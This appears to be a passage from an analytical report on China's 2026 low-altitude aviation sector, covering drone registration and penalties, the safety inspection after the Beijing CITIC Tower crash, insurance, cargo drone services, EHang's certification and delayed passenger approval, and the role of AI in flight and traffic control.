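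By the middle of 2026 China had 4.788 million registered drones, 46 percent more than six months earlier, according to 每日经济新闻's *民航局：上半年，实名登记无人机总数突破478.8万架* (2026). By September the total was 5.42 million. Much of the increase may come from owners registering drones they already had. A dealer in Nanchang told Jiangxi Daily that sales fell by about 30 percent in the first four months of 2026, while the number of used drones it bought back doubled. One dealer's experience proves little about the national market, but it is more consistent with existing owners rushing to comply than with a surge in purchases.

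### Penalties and city bans

Police can fine someone up to 500 yuan for flying a small or lighter drone in controlled airspace without approval. In serious cases, the fine is 1,000 to 10,000 yuan and the police confiscate the drone. Since 1 January 2026, a revised public order law has also allowed them to detain offenders for five to ten days in more serious cases. This detention is an administrative penalty, which the police impose without a trial, although Jiangxi Daily calls it criminal detention.

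Drone operators can break the rules on an ordinary job. In a recent case in Shaoyang County, Hunan, a man surnamed Huang accepted work measuring a bamboo-covered mountain and flew his drone to 500 metres, more than four times the limit for flying without approval. Police fined him 3,000 yuan, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Tightens Drone Airspace Enforcement* (2026). Hunan's larger open area did not cover his flight because it extends only to 120 metres. The police reminded owners to register on a provincial police platform as well as on UOM, though registering twice somewhat undermines the purpose of a national register.

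Beijing has the strictest controls. Since 1 May 2026 the city has banned the sale of drones, Caixin reported, and nobody may carry or ship a drone or its core components into the municipality. A hobbyist in Jiangxi who used to change planes in Beijing now has to travel through other cities. The ban is hard to reconcile with the capital's target of 100 billion yuan in annual low-altitude output by 2027. Local companies can still design drones and sell services elsewhere, but they have few chances to show customers a working product.

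In July 2026, Shanghai banned drones and other slow, low-flying aircraft for six days for the World AI Conference. The city exempted approved flights for deliveries, rescue, tourism, city management and passenger transport, according to 钛媒体's *上海：7月15日0时至2026年7月20日24时期间，在本市禁止无人机等“低慢小”航空器施放、飞行* (2026). With these exemptions, a delivery company could keep its contracts during a security operation.

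### The 2026 safety self-inspection

On 26 June 2026 a small plane hit the CITIC Tower, Beijing's tallest building. The pilot died and 13 people were hurt. Sing Tao Daily reported that investigators classified the crash as endangering public safety for personal reasons, which implies a deliberate act.

A safety check of general aviation (civil flying outside the airlines) followed within weeks. Companies had to examine their staff, aircraft and safety management, then pass a review before flying again. Caixin reported on 10 September that some flights had resumed after more than two months, and that progress varied widely between operators. At branches of the Civil Aviation Flight University, students who were ready could fly solo again from 6 September, but instructors could give no more than an hour of dual training a day. Caixin did not give a reason for the check, but the timing strongly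 suggests that the crash prompted it.

The authorities also tightened the rules within 300 kilometres of central Beijing, an area larger than the United Kingdom. *China restricts low-altitude aviation near Beijing after plane crash* (Jennings, 2026) reports additional screening of pilots, which has affected mountain tours and flights near the Great Wall. *China tightens low-altitude aviation regulations near Beijing* (China Economic Review, 2026) adds that the curbs affected farm flights north of the capital but should hardly affect drones, which were already barred from much of that airspace. These details come from one analyst who asked not to be named.

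About three weeks after the crash, the CAAC's regional office suspended two Beijing companies over major safety hazards. Neither had flown for a long time, so the suspensions probably had little effect on traffic. The background reviews may matter more, because the revised law, which took effect five days after the crash, provides for checks on aviation staff in its chapter on aviation security. Regulators now have a firm basis for making such checks routine.

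The word *anquan*, which can mean safety or security, covers both parts of the response, but they deal with different dangers. Inspecting engines and maintenance records can prevent an accident but would hardly stop a pilot who meant to hit a building. Regulators grounded flying schools and tour operators across the country for weeks after what seems to have been one person's act. A shorter pause for background checks might have addressed that danger at lower cost, unless the inspections found serious faults that nobody has published.

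### Compulsory insurance

The NDRC and other departments have issued a plan for low-altitude insurance. According to Xinhua's research institute, they aim to set up a basic system of compulsory liability insurance for drones by 2027 and a policy framework for all low-altitude insurance by 2030. Liability insurance pays people harmed by an aircraft, such as a pedestrian hit by a falling parcel. Damage to the drone itself needs separate cover.

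Much of this cover is already compulsory. The 2024 regulations require liability insurance for all commercial drone flights, and for private flights with drones in the small class or above. Operators without it face fines of 2,000 to 20,000 yuan. But China has lacked a working system, with standard policies, minimum payouts and an easy way to check who has cover. Zhejiang's civil aviation regulation, in force since October, also directs transport and financial regulators to improve drone liability insurance, which 浙江日报 describes as lagging behind the industry.

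Drone insurance is difficult to price because insurers have little experience of drone accidents. In a hypothetical case where one delivery flight in 100,000 causes damage and the average claim is 200,000 yuan, premiums must average 2 yuan per flight to cover claims. If the true rate is one in 10,000, they must average 20 yuan, which could be more than the customer pays for the delivery. Insurers therefore need flight records as well as accident reports to estimate the accident rate. Registration and broadcasting should help if insurers can see the data.

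Liangping's trial subsidies for insurance are a sensible use of public money in the meantime, since insurers need claims records from early customers to set later premiums. The planners will also have to decide whether to require insurance for hobbyists with light drones, who don't need it now. A 900-gram camera drone can injure someone badly, but requiring every owner to buy a complicated policy would encourage people to fly uninsured.

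### Are the airspace rules too late?

The CAAC published draft regulations on airspace management in December 2023, but they were not yet in force in February 2026, according to CTILS. In October 2026, experts quoted by Xinhua were still asking for detailed rules on grading airspace and for coordination between provinces. Under the national guide to low-altitude standards, a basic system of standards is expected by 2027 and more than 300 standards by 2030. Meanwhile, cities are signing contracts and building landing sites without knowing which routes they will be able to use.

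Regulators reply that they have to see and control aircraft before they can open more airspace, and a CAAC official told Jiangxi Daily almost exactly this. Drones and helicopters increasingly fly at the same heights, and a collision could kill people who never agreed to the risk. The June crash gave officials another reason for caution, even though the aircraft had a pilot on board.

These reasons are persuasive for airports, military sites and central Beijing, but they do not explain why a company with an approved drone must prepare different paperwork in the next province, or why Hunan needs a second register. Such duplication can even reduce safety, because a contractor like Huang is more likely to skip a procedure that is slow or hard to understand. Zhejiang's regulation puts open-airspace maps, flight plans, applications and monitoring on one provincial platform. This should simplify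 flights within the province, but it will not simplify a route into Jiangsu unless the two provinces connect their systems.

The controls have not obviously reduced flying. Drones flew 26.4 million hours in the first half of 2026, only 8 percent more than a year earlier, and growth was much slower than in 2025. By the end of September, however, the total had reached 54.1 million hours, more than in the whole of 2025. Summer crop spraying explains part of the jump, and the authorities may also be recording more flights because new drones report their position. The figures combine hobby and commercial flights, so they do not show how many businesses gave up flying.

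In a Chinese journal article, Pan, Wang and Zhang (2026) propose stricter control of large, fast aircraft, while operators of small, slow ones would only have to file their flights and be liable for any harm afterwards. This is better than varying the rules by province, because the level of control would depend on the danger. The system would need working insurance and reliable identification, since a victim cannot claim against an unknown pilot. At the October forum, a researcher on the low-altitude economy also raised the problem of who bears legal responsibility when AI helps to approve a flight.

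Farm drones may be the first to benefit from a more flexible approach. Caixin reported on 1 December that regulators plan to set aside dedicated airspace for them, because the approval process does not suit short jobs that come up without notice. A farmer waiting for the wind to drop before spraying cannot always apply by noon the day before, and a drone flying a few metres above a rice field poses little danger to airliners.

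## Certifying air taxis and putting cargo drones into service

Cargo drones make daily deliveries in several Chinese cities, but in autumn 2026 the first air taxi with a full set of Chinese certificates was still waiting for permission to sell tickets. This fits the rollout order MIIT set out in November, which puts cargo before passengers, separate airspace before shared airspace, and outer suburbs before city centres.

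### Why cargo goes first

Each of the three parts of the sequence protects different people. Cargo drones carry no one who could die in a crash. Controllers keep separate airspace clear of other traffic, so a drone that drifts off course there is unlikely to hit a helicopter. If a drone crashes over the outer suburbs, the wreckage will probably land in a field.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows the effect of location. Suppose the debris from a crash covers 100 square metres. On average, an area that size contains 0.01 people in an outer suburb with 100 people per square kilometre, and two people in a city district with 20,000 per square kilometre. Buildings would shelter many of them, but the crash still puts 200 times as many people at risk in the city. To keep the expected harm equal, the city aircraft would have to fail 200 times less often.

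GGII, a Chinese market research firm, had already described nearly the same approach in a report of 10 August, adding that pilot projects come before wider use. Caixin reported GGII's forecast that cargo eVTOLs (electric aircraft that take off vertically) will be the first to become an industry, and that regulators may relax the limits on passenger flights along fixed routes once freight operations have matured.

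MIIT can encourage this order but cannot enforce it, because the CAAC certifies aircraft and the airspace authorities open routes. Companies have already departed from it. The food delivery company Meituan flies drones in Shenzhen, one of China's most crowded cities, and the air taxi company EHang flies from a park in Hefei. The order is therefore a better guide to what officials will approve next than to how the industry has grown.

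Putting cargo first also assumes that freight flights produce evidence about passenger safety. How much they produce depends on the aircraft. EHang is developing a freight version of its air taxi, and its flights would test much of the same equipment. Regulators can learn far less about a two-seat air taxi from meal-delivery drones.

### Cargo services in operation

A November newsletter from Xinhua's research institute has figures for several services.

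| Service | Reported scale | Load or time |
|---|---|---|
| Meituan, Shenzhen | More than 50 routes and 1.4 million flights | Mostly meals and small goods |
| Putuo district, Zhoushan | 33 island routes, over 38 flights a day, more than 16,000 orders in total | 15 percent of the catch leaving the islands |
| Ezhou to Wuhan | Opened in August 2026 | About 30 minutes, against two hours by road |
| Binhai, Tianjin | A dedicated emergency route | Blood and medicines in 18 minutes instead of an hour |
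| Chengdu | The city's first regular urban freight route | 10 kilograms per drone |

The institute promotes the industry and does not link to company accounts or government records, but some of its figures can be checked against others. Its total of 1.4 million flights for Meituan over several years is plausible given the 800,000 delivery flights in all of Guangdong in 2025. However, the institute counts flights rather than deliveries, so a drone's empty return trip may count as a second flight. It is also unclear whether the total covers only Shenzhen or all the cities where Meituan flies.

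In Zhoushan, 16,000 orders at 38 a day would take about 14 months, which is reasonable for a young network. The 15 percent share of the catch is harder to believe. Even if every flight carried 50 kilograms of fish, the drones would move less than two tonnes a day, a tiny amount for one of China's main fishing areas. The figure probably refers to a narrower category, such as live seafood from a few islands.

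The Ezhou route starts at Huahu Airport, a large freight hub. It takes two hours by road, much less than the routes the experts in Liangping considered most promising. The route may still make sense for urgent parcels. But if a parcel reaches Wuhan 90 minutes earlier and then waits for the same morning van, the customer gains nothing. The 30 minutes also covers only the trip between the two places, not delivery to the door.

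Xinhua's institute gives no cost per delivery for any of these services, although cost decides whether they can last without subsidies. That cost depends largely on the number of flights. If the landing sites, drone and remote staff for one route cost 2,000 yuan a day, and each flight added 5 yuan for electricity and wear, a delivery would cost 2,005 yuan with one flight a day and 25 yuan with 100. The Zhoushan routes average just over one flight a day each. Their operators can share drones and staff between routes, so their cost per delivery should be well below 2,005 yuan, but it is probably far above Meituan's.

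Fengyi, a drone logistics company, was the first in China to receive an operating certificate for civil drones. It carries parcels, refrigerated medical supplies, farm produce and building materials. Its government affairs director, Chen Xiaohui, told Xinhua that demand, infrastructure, operating costs and standards remain obstacles. Caixin reported in May that DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, expected neither drone logistics nor passenger eVTOLs to operate at scale in the short term.

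Larger aircraft could serve longer routes. ChinaTechNews' *Drone Surge Across China Expands From Heavy Cargo Aircraft to Mountain Power* (2026) describes trials of the Changying-8, a seven-tonne drone that can carry 3.5 tonnes and land on a 200-metre runway. Engineers tested parachute drops from 300 metres and the timing of the cargo's exit from the hold. Ground crews can load or unload the drone in 15 minutes. Its developers give a maximum range of more than 3,000 kilometres, but aircraft can seldom fly their maximum range with a full load. The developers plan to use it for regional freight, island supplies and disaster relief.

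Other heavy cargo drones have moved beyond trials. AutoFlight's V2000CG was the first uncrewed cargo eVTOL in the one-tonne class to receive Chinese airworthiness certification. Tianyu Hangtong, a Xinjiang company, has 20 export orders for its large Hongyan drone and a certificate from Indonesia, which state television called the world's first export airworthiness certificate for a drone. Besides certification, customers will want to know how often the aircraft can fly and what each tonne costs to carry.

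### The four certificates

Airworthiness certification is the regulator's finding that an aircraft design, and each aircraft built to it, is safe to fly. An air taxi service needs three certificates for the aircraft and one for the company that flies it. EHang's EH216-S, a two-seat aircraft with no pilot on board, has completed this process.

| Certificate | What the CAAC checks | Date for the EH216-S |
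|---|---|---|
| Type | Whether the design meets the safety requirements | October 2023 |
| Airworthiness | Whether one particular aircraft matches the approved design and is in safe condition | December 2023 |
| Production | Whether the factory can keep building aircraft to that design | April 2024 |
| Operator | Whether a company has the staff, maintenance and procedures to run flights safely | March 2025 |

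Each check can catch a fault that the others miss. Tests for the type certificate should reveal a rotor blade design that is too weak. If the design is sound but the factory switches to a cheaper glue, inspectors have to catch the change in the production checks. A well-made aircraft can be damaged in transport, so an inspector also has to look at the individual aircraft. An operator can also make a sound aircraft dangerous by charging its batteries in extreme heat.

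Fei Weixin, an executive at EHang's Hefei branch, says in *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (2026), an article from the state news site China.org.cn, that the company's aircraft has 16 rotors and can keep flying safely if some of them fail. This redundancy can greatly improve safety. If each rotor fails independently once in 100,000 flights, at least one of the 16 will fail about once in 6,250 flights, but two will fail on the same flight only about once in 83 million.

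However, this calculation holds only if the failures are independent. A software error or a battery fire could stop several rotors at once. If such an event happened once in a million flights, it would be far more dangerous than two separate motor faults, and adding rotors would not help. A regulator therefore has to examine the parts that all the rotors share.

### Waiting to sell tickets

By the end of March 2025, EHang and its Hefei partner, Hey Airlines, had all four certificates. Hey Airlines is a joint venture between EHang and the city agency that manages state-owned assets. EHang planned to start selling tickets in March 2026, according to Caixin's *监管收紧致载人业务前景不明 亿航撤回6亿元年营收指引* (2026). When National Business Daily reporters visited the Hefei site that July, it was still in trial operation. People could book a flight through a phone app, but the company did not have approval to sell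 tickets to the public.

On 25 August EHang's founder, Hu Huazhi, told investors that the June crash of a light aircraft in Beijing had delayed the approval. Hu said the crash had no direct connection with EHang's aircraft, and that neither demand nor safety was the problem. The chief financial officer, Yang Jiahong, said regulators were still working out the policies and supporting arrangements for commercial passenger flights, so the starting date was very uncertain.

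Yang's account suggests that the crash was only part of the reason, since EHang had already missed its March date three months earlier. It also means that a company can hold all four certificates, having passed every published test of its aircraft and organisation, and still need a further decision on terms that the government has not finished writing. Hu calls certification only an "admission ticket" to operations.

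On 8 September, China.org.cn still described commercial service in Hefei as a future step, although more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights had taken place there. No approval appears to have followed by early December.

The delay has been expensive for EHang. It delivered 36 aircraft in the second quarter of 2026, down from 52 a year earlier, and 40 in the first half as a whole. Its first-half revenue was 104 million yuan, 17.3 percent of the 600 million it had forecast for the year, and it withdrew the forecast. It lost 128 million yuan in the second quarter and had 930 million in cash and investments at the end of June, which would last a little under two years at that rate of loss.

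EHang is looking for income that doesn't depend on passengers in China. In the second quarter it put on 22 drone light shows and delivered 520 drones for such shows. EHang (2026) also reported progress with trial programmes in Thailand and Hong Kong, in which regulators supervise flights under special conditions. The company hopes to receive a Thai commercial operating certificate before the end of 2026. If Thailand approves paid flights first, Chinese regulators will be able to study a Chinese air taxi in regular service abroad before they allow it at home.

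### How much the flight record proves

EHang's case for approval rests largely on its flight experience. Xinhua's *Ride the Future｜Passengers share* (2026) reports that the EH216-S has made nearly 100,000 flights in 23 countries. National Business Daily gives the same total for the whole EH216 series, which also includes firefighting and freight models, so other models may have made some of the flights. Neither outlet reports how many of the flights carried people.

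Even 100,000 flights without a serious accident would be limited evidence of safety. After *n* trials with no failure, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, which here is one serious accident in 33,000 flights. The true rate could be much lower, but 100,000 flights are too few to establish that. At one in 33,000, a fleet of 100 air taxis each making 20 flights a day would have a serious accident about every 17 days.

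For air taxis that carry paying passengers, the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, requires that each type of catastrophic failure occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, and that no single fault cause one. No company could fly nearly enough hours to prove that rate, so engineers have to support it by testing components and calculating how their faults combine. EHang's flight total, and the 4.94 out of 5 that passengers gave in its satisfaction survey, are useful to a business planning a service but cannot replace that analysis.

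### The CAAC's standards of 2026

When EHang applied for a type certificate for its EH216-S, China had no general standard for that kind of passenger aircraft. The CAAC wrote special conditions for that model alone, and certification took nearly three years. Repeating this for every new model would be slow, and a designer might build a prototype before learning that the regulator required something different.

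In 2026 the CAAC issued airworthiness standards for powered-lift aircraft and for restricted-category drones. Xinhua's institute reports that the CAAC also published the world's first complete set of certification guidance specifically for eVTOLs.

A powered-lift aircraft, in the usual American definition, takes off vertically on engine power but relies on wings in forward flight. This design can travel further on the same battery, because wings need less energy than rotors to hold an aircraft up. Switching between the two modes adds a danger, since the rotors have to support the aircraft until the wings can. EHang's newer VT35 has wings and would meet the American definition, while the wingless EH216-S would not.

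"Restricted category" generally means that an aircraft is approved only for particular jobs or places. A freight drone might qualify for flights over thinly populated land with less evidence than a regulator would need for flights over a city, because the amount of proof depends on who could get hurt. This matches MIIT's order of rollout. An operator can't use a restricted approval for mountain deliveries to fly downtown.

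China and the United States differ on whether an air taxi needs a pilot on board. In October 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a rule on training and licensing pilots for powered-lift aircraft, and the leading American companies plan to start with a pilot at the controls. The CAAC had approved a passenger aircraft with no pilot on board a year before the US rule. Removing the pilot saves weight and wages and makes room for another paying passenger, but the software or someone on the ground then has to handle anything unexpected, such as a crane in the flight path.

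Published standards should reduce the time spent settling what a company must prove, but not the time spent on tests. Zhu Keli told Xinhua that passenger eVTOLs take a long time to certify and that China is short of qualified reviewers. Several companies are now seeking certificates at the same time, and the CAAC cannot train experienced reviewers as quickly as it can publish a standard.

Xinhua's research institute notes that regulators usually do not allow certified passenger aircraft to fly over densely populated areas, which is a problem for tourism companies because scenic areas attract crowds. It is a bigger problem for air taxis, because the customers most likely to pay for a quick trip across town live where the aircraft generally cannot fly. China.org.cn presents the EH216-S as well suited to cities because it is quiet, produces no emissions and can land on rooftops, but until regulators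 relax the limits, sightseeing in a large park or across a lake is a more realistic first business.

### Govy and XPeng

Carmakers have entered the industry too, and the two best-known Chinese entrants belong to the car groups GAC and XPeng. Gasgoo's *Flying Cars* (2026), an article on a car industry news site, described the business in June as on the "eve of commercialization".

GAC's flying-car company, Govy, finished its factory in Guangzhou in May 2026. In November, Xinhua's institute reported that Govy planned to complete certification of its AirCab by the end of the year and then begin mass production and deliveries. It had nearly 2,000 "intent" orders worth more than 3.3 billion yuan, or about 1.65 million yuan ($240,000) per aircraft.

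An intent order records a customer's interest but usually does not commit the customer to buy. If one in ten became a sale, Govy would sell 200 aircraft for about 330 million yuan, which would still be a lot by present standards. EHang, despite its certificates, delivered 40 aircraft in six months. At that pace, delivering 2,000 would take 25 years. Buyers who hope to run paid flights also have good reason to wait until EHang receives permission to sell tickets.

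XPeng's Land Aircraft Carrier is a large van with a two-seat aircraft that detaches from the back. By November 2025 the company had started trial production and reported more than 7,000 orders, with deliveries planned for 2026. It markets the vehicle largely to individuals for leisure, so the business doesn't depend on ticket sales. But a private owner may leave the aircraft in a garage for months and then fly it with a passenger, whereas an airline can train its staff and inspect its aircraft every day. The order total also doesn't show how many customers have received a vehicle, or how many live near airspace where they could use it.

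### Two accidents

In one of the industry's most public accidents, two XPeng aircraft collided on 16 September 2025 while rehearsing a formation flight for an air show in Changchun, in the north-east. One landed normally, but the other was damaged and caught fire on landing. The company said everyone at the site was safe and the aircraft had been too close together.

Formation flying is riskier than ordinary travel, so the collision is weak evidence about how safe a single aircraft would be. It is more relevant to the rule about separate airspace, because the two aircraft hit each other even though they came from the same company and were following a shared plan. Avoiding collisions is harder when aircraft from different makers share the sky with helicopters and hobby drones.

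The June 2026 crash into Beijing's CITIC Tower had a much greater effect on the industry, although it involved an older kind of aircraft with a human pilot. According to AP's *A small plane has crashed into a Beijing high-rise* (2026), the two-seat Sunward SA60L had taken off about 50 kilometres east of the city. Aviation Week's *Light Aircraft's Beijing Skyscraper Crash Blamed On 'Personal Reasons'* (2026) reports that the authorities concluded the pilot had had suicidal thoughts.

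Caixin reported in August that regulators had become more cautious about the entire low-altitude industry since late June, which slowed approvals, the acceptance of finished aircraft and the start of commercial services. EHang's delay was in Hefei, almost 900 kilometres from Beijing. In July, an analyst quoted by China Economic Review had expected the new restrictions around the capital to have little effect on uncrewed air taxis. That was a reasonable reading of the restrictions, but it did not account for regulators' wider caution.

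There is a case for this wider caution, because the crash showed how quickly a small aircraft can reach a crowded building in one of the most heavily guarded cities in the world. A pilotless air taxi removes the danger of a suicidal pilot, but someone could try to take over its control link or load it with explosives. Regulators need to know that operators can prevent both before hundreds of these aircraft fly near offices and homes. But delaying EHang's ticket sales does little to address these dangers, because the trial flights in Hefei expose people on the ground to them whether or not the passengers have paid.

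Secrecy makes it harder to learn from the crash. AP reported that posts about it disappeared from Chinese social media and that a Caixin article on the casualties became inaccessible the next day. Airlines became safer partly because investigators published what went wrong and competitors corrected the same faults. Air taxi companies have much less experience, so they need detailed reports even more.

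### AI in flight and traffic control

An aircraft can fly without a pilot while using little or no AI that learns from data. Ordinary control software can hold a height, follow a programmed route and return to base when the battery runs low. Officials still often describe low-altitude aircraft as intelligent. The MIIT official who set out the order of rollout listed intelligent aircraft as one of four directions for the industry, along with uncrewed, electric and connected aircraft.

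Learned software is more useful for tasks that programmers cannot describe completely, such as recognising a kite string or a person on a landing pad, but it is harder to certify. A reviewer can check a rule that tells the aircraft to land at 20 percent battery, but cannot inspect a trained model to find every object it might mistake for empty ground. One cautious approach is to let such a model warn of obstacles while simpler software keeps the aircraft within fixed limits. China has helped lead work on an international standard for drone sensing and obstacle avoidance, which Economic Daily says fills a gap in the field.

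Traffic control needs automation more, because the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of aircraft. Ten aircraft form 45 pairs that could collide, and 100 form 4,950. Controllers who speak to each pilot by radio could not manage a city full of delivery drones.

Shenzhen plans to finish SILAS, a system for monitoring its main low-altitude airspace around the clock, by the end of 2026. In August, Guiyang opened a flight service platform that brings together the city's airspace data. Officials in Liangping have divided the sky below 6,000 metres into 20 layers on a three-dimensional map. Xinhua's institute reports that this made flying about 30 percent more efficient, but doesn't explain what it measured. MIIT and four other departments want mobile networks to cover routes below 300 metres where operators need coverage, so that drones can report their positions and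 receive instructions.

Most of this is data collection and ordinary computing. The published descriptions do not specify which decisions, if any, AI makes by itself. A system that alerts a controller to two converging drones needs less proof than one that reroutes them without the controller's approval, since the controller can still notice a mistake. A central system could also fail or lose its connection at a busy time, so each aircraft would still need to detect obstacles and land safely without it.
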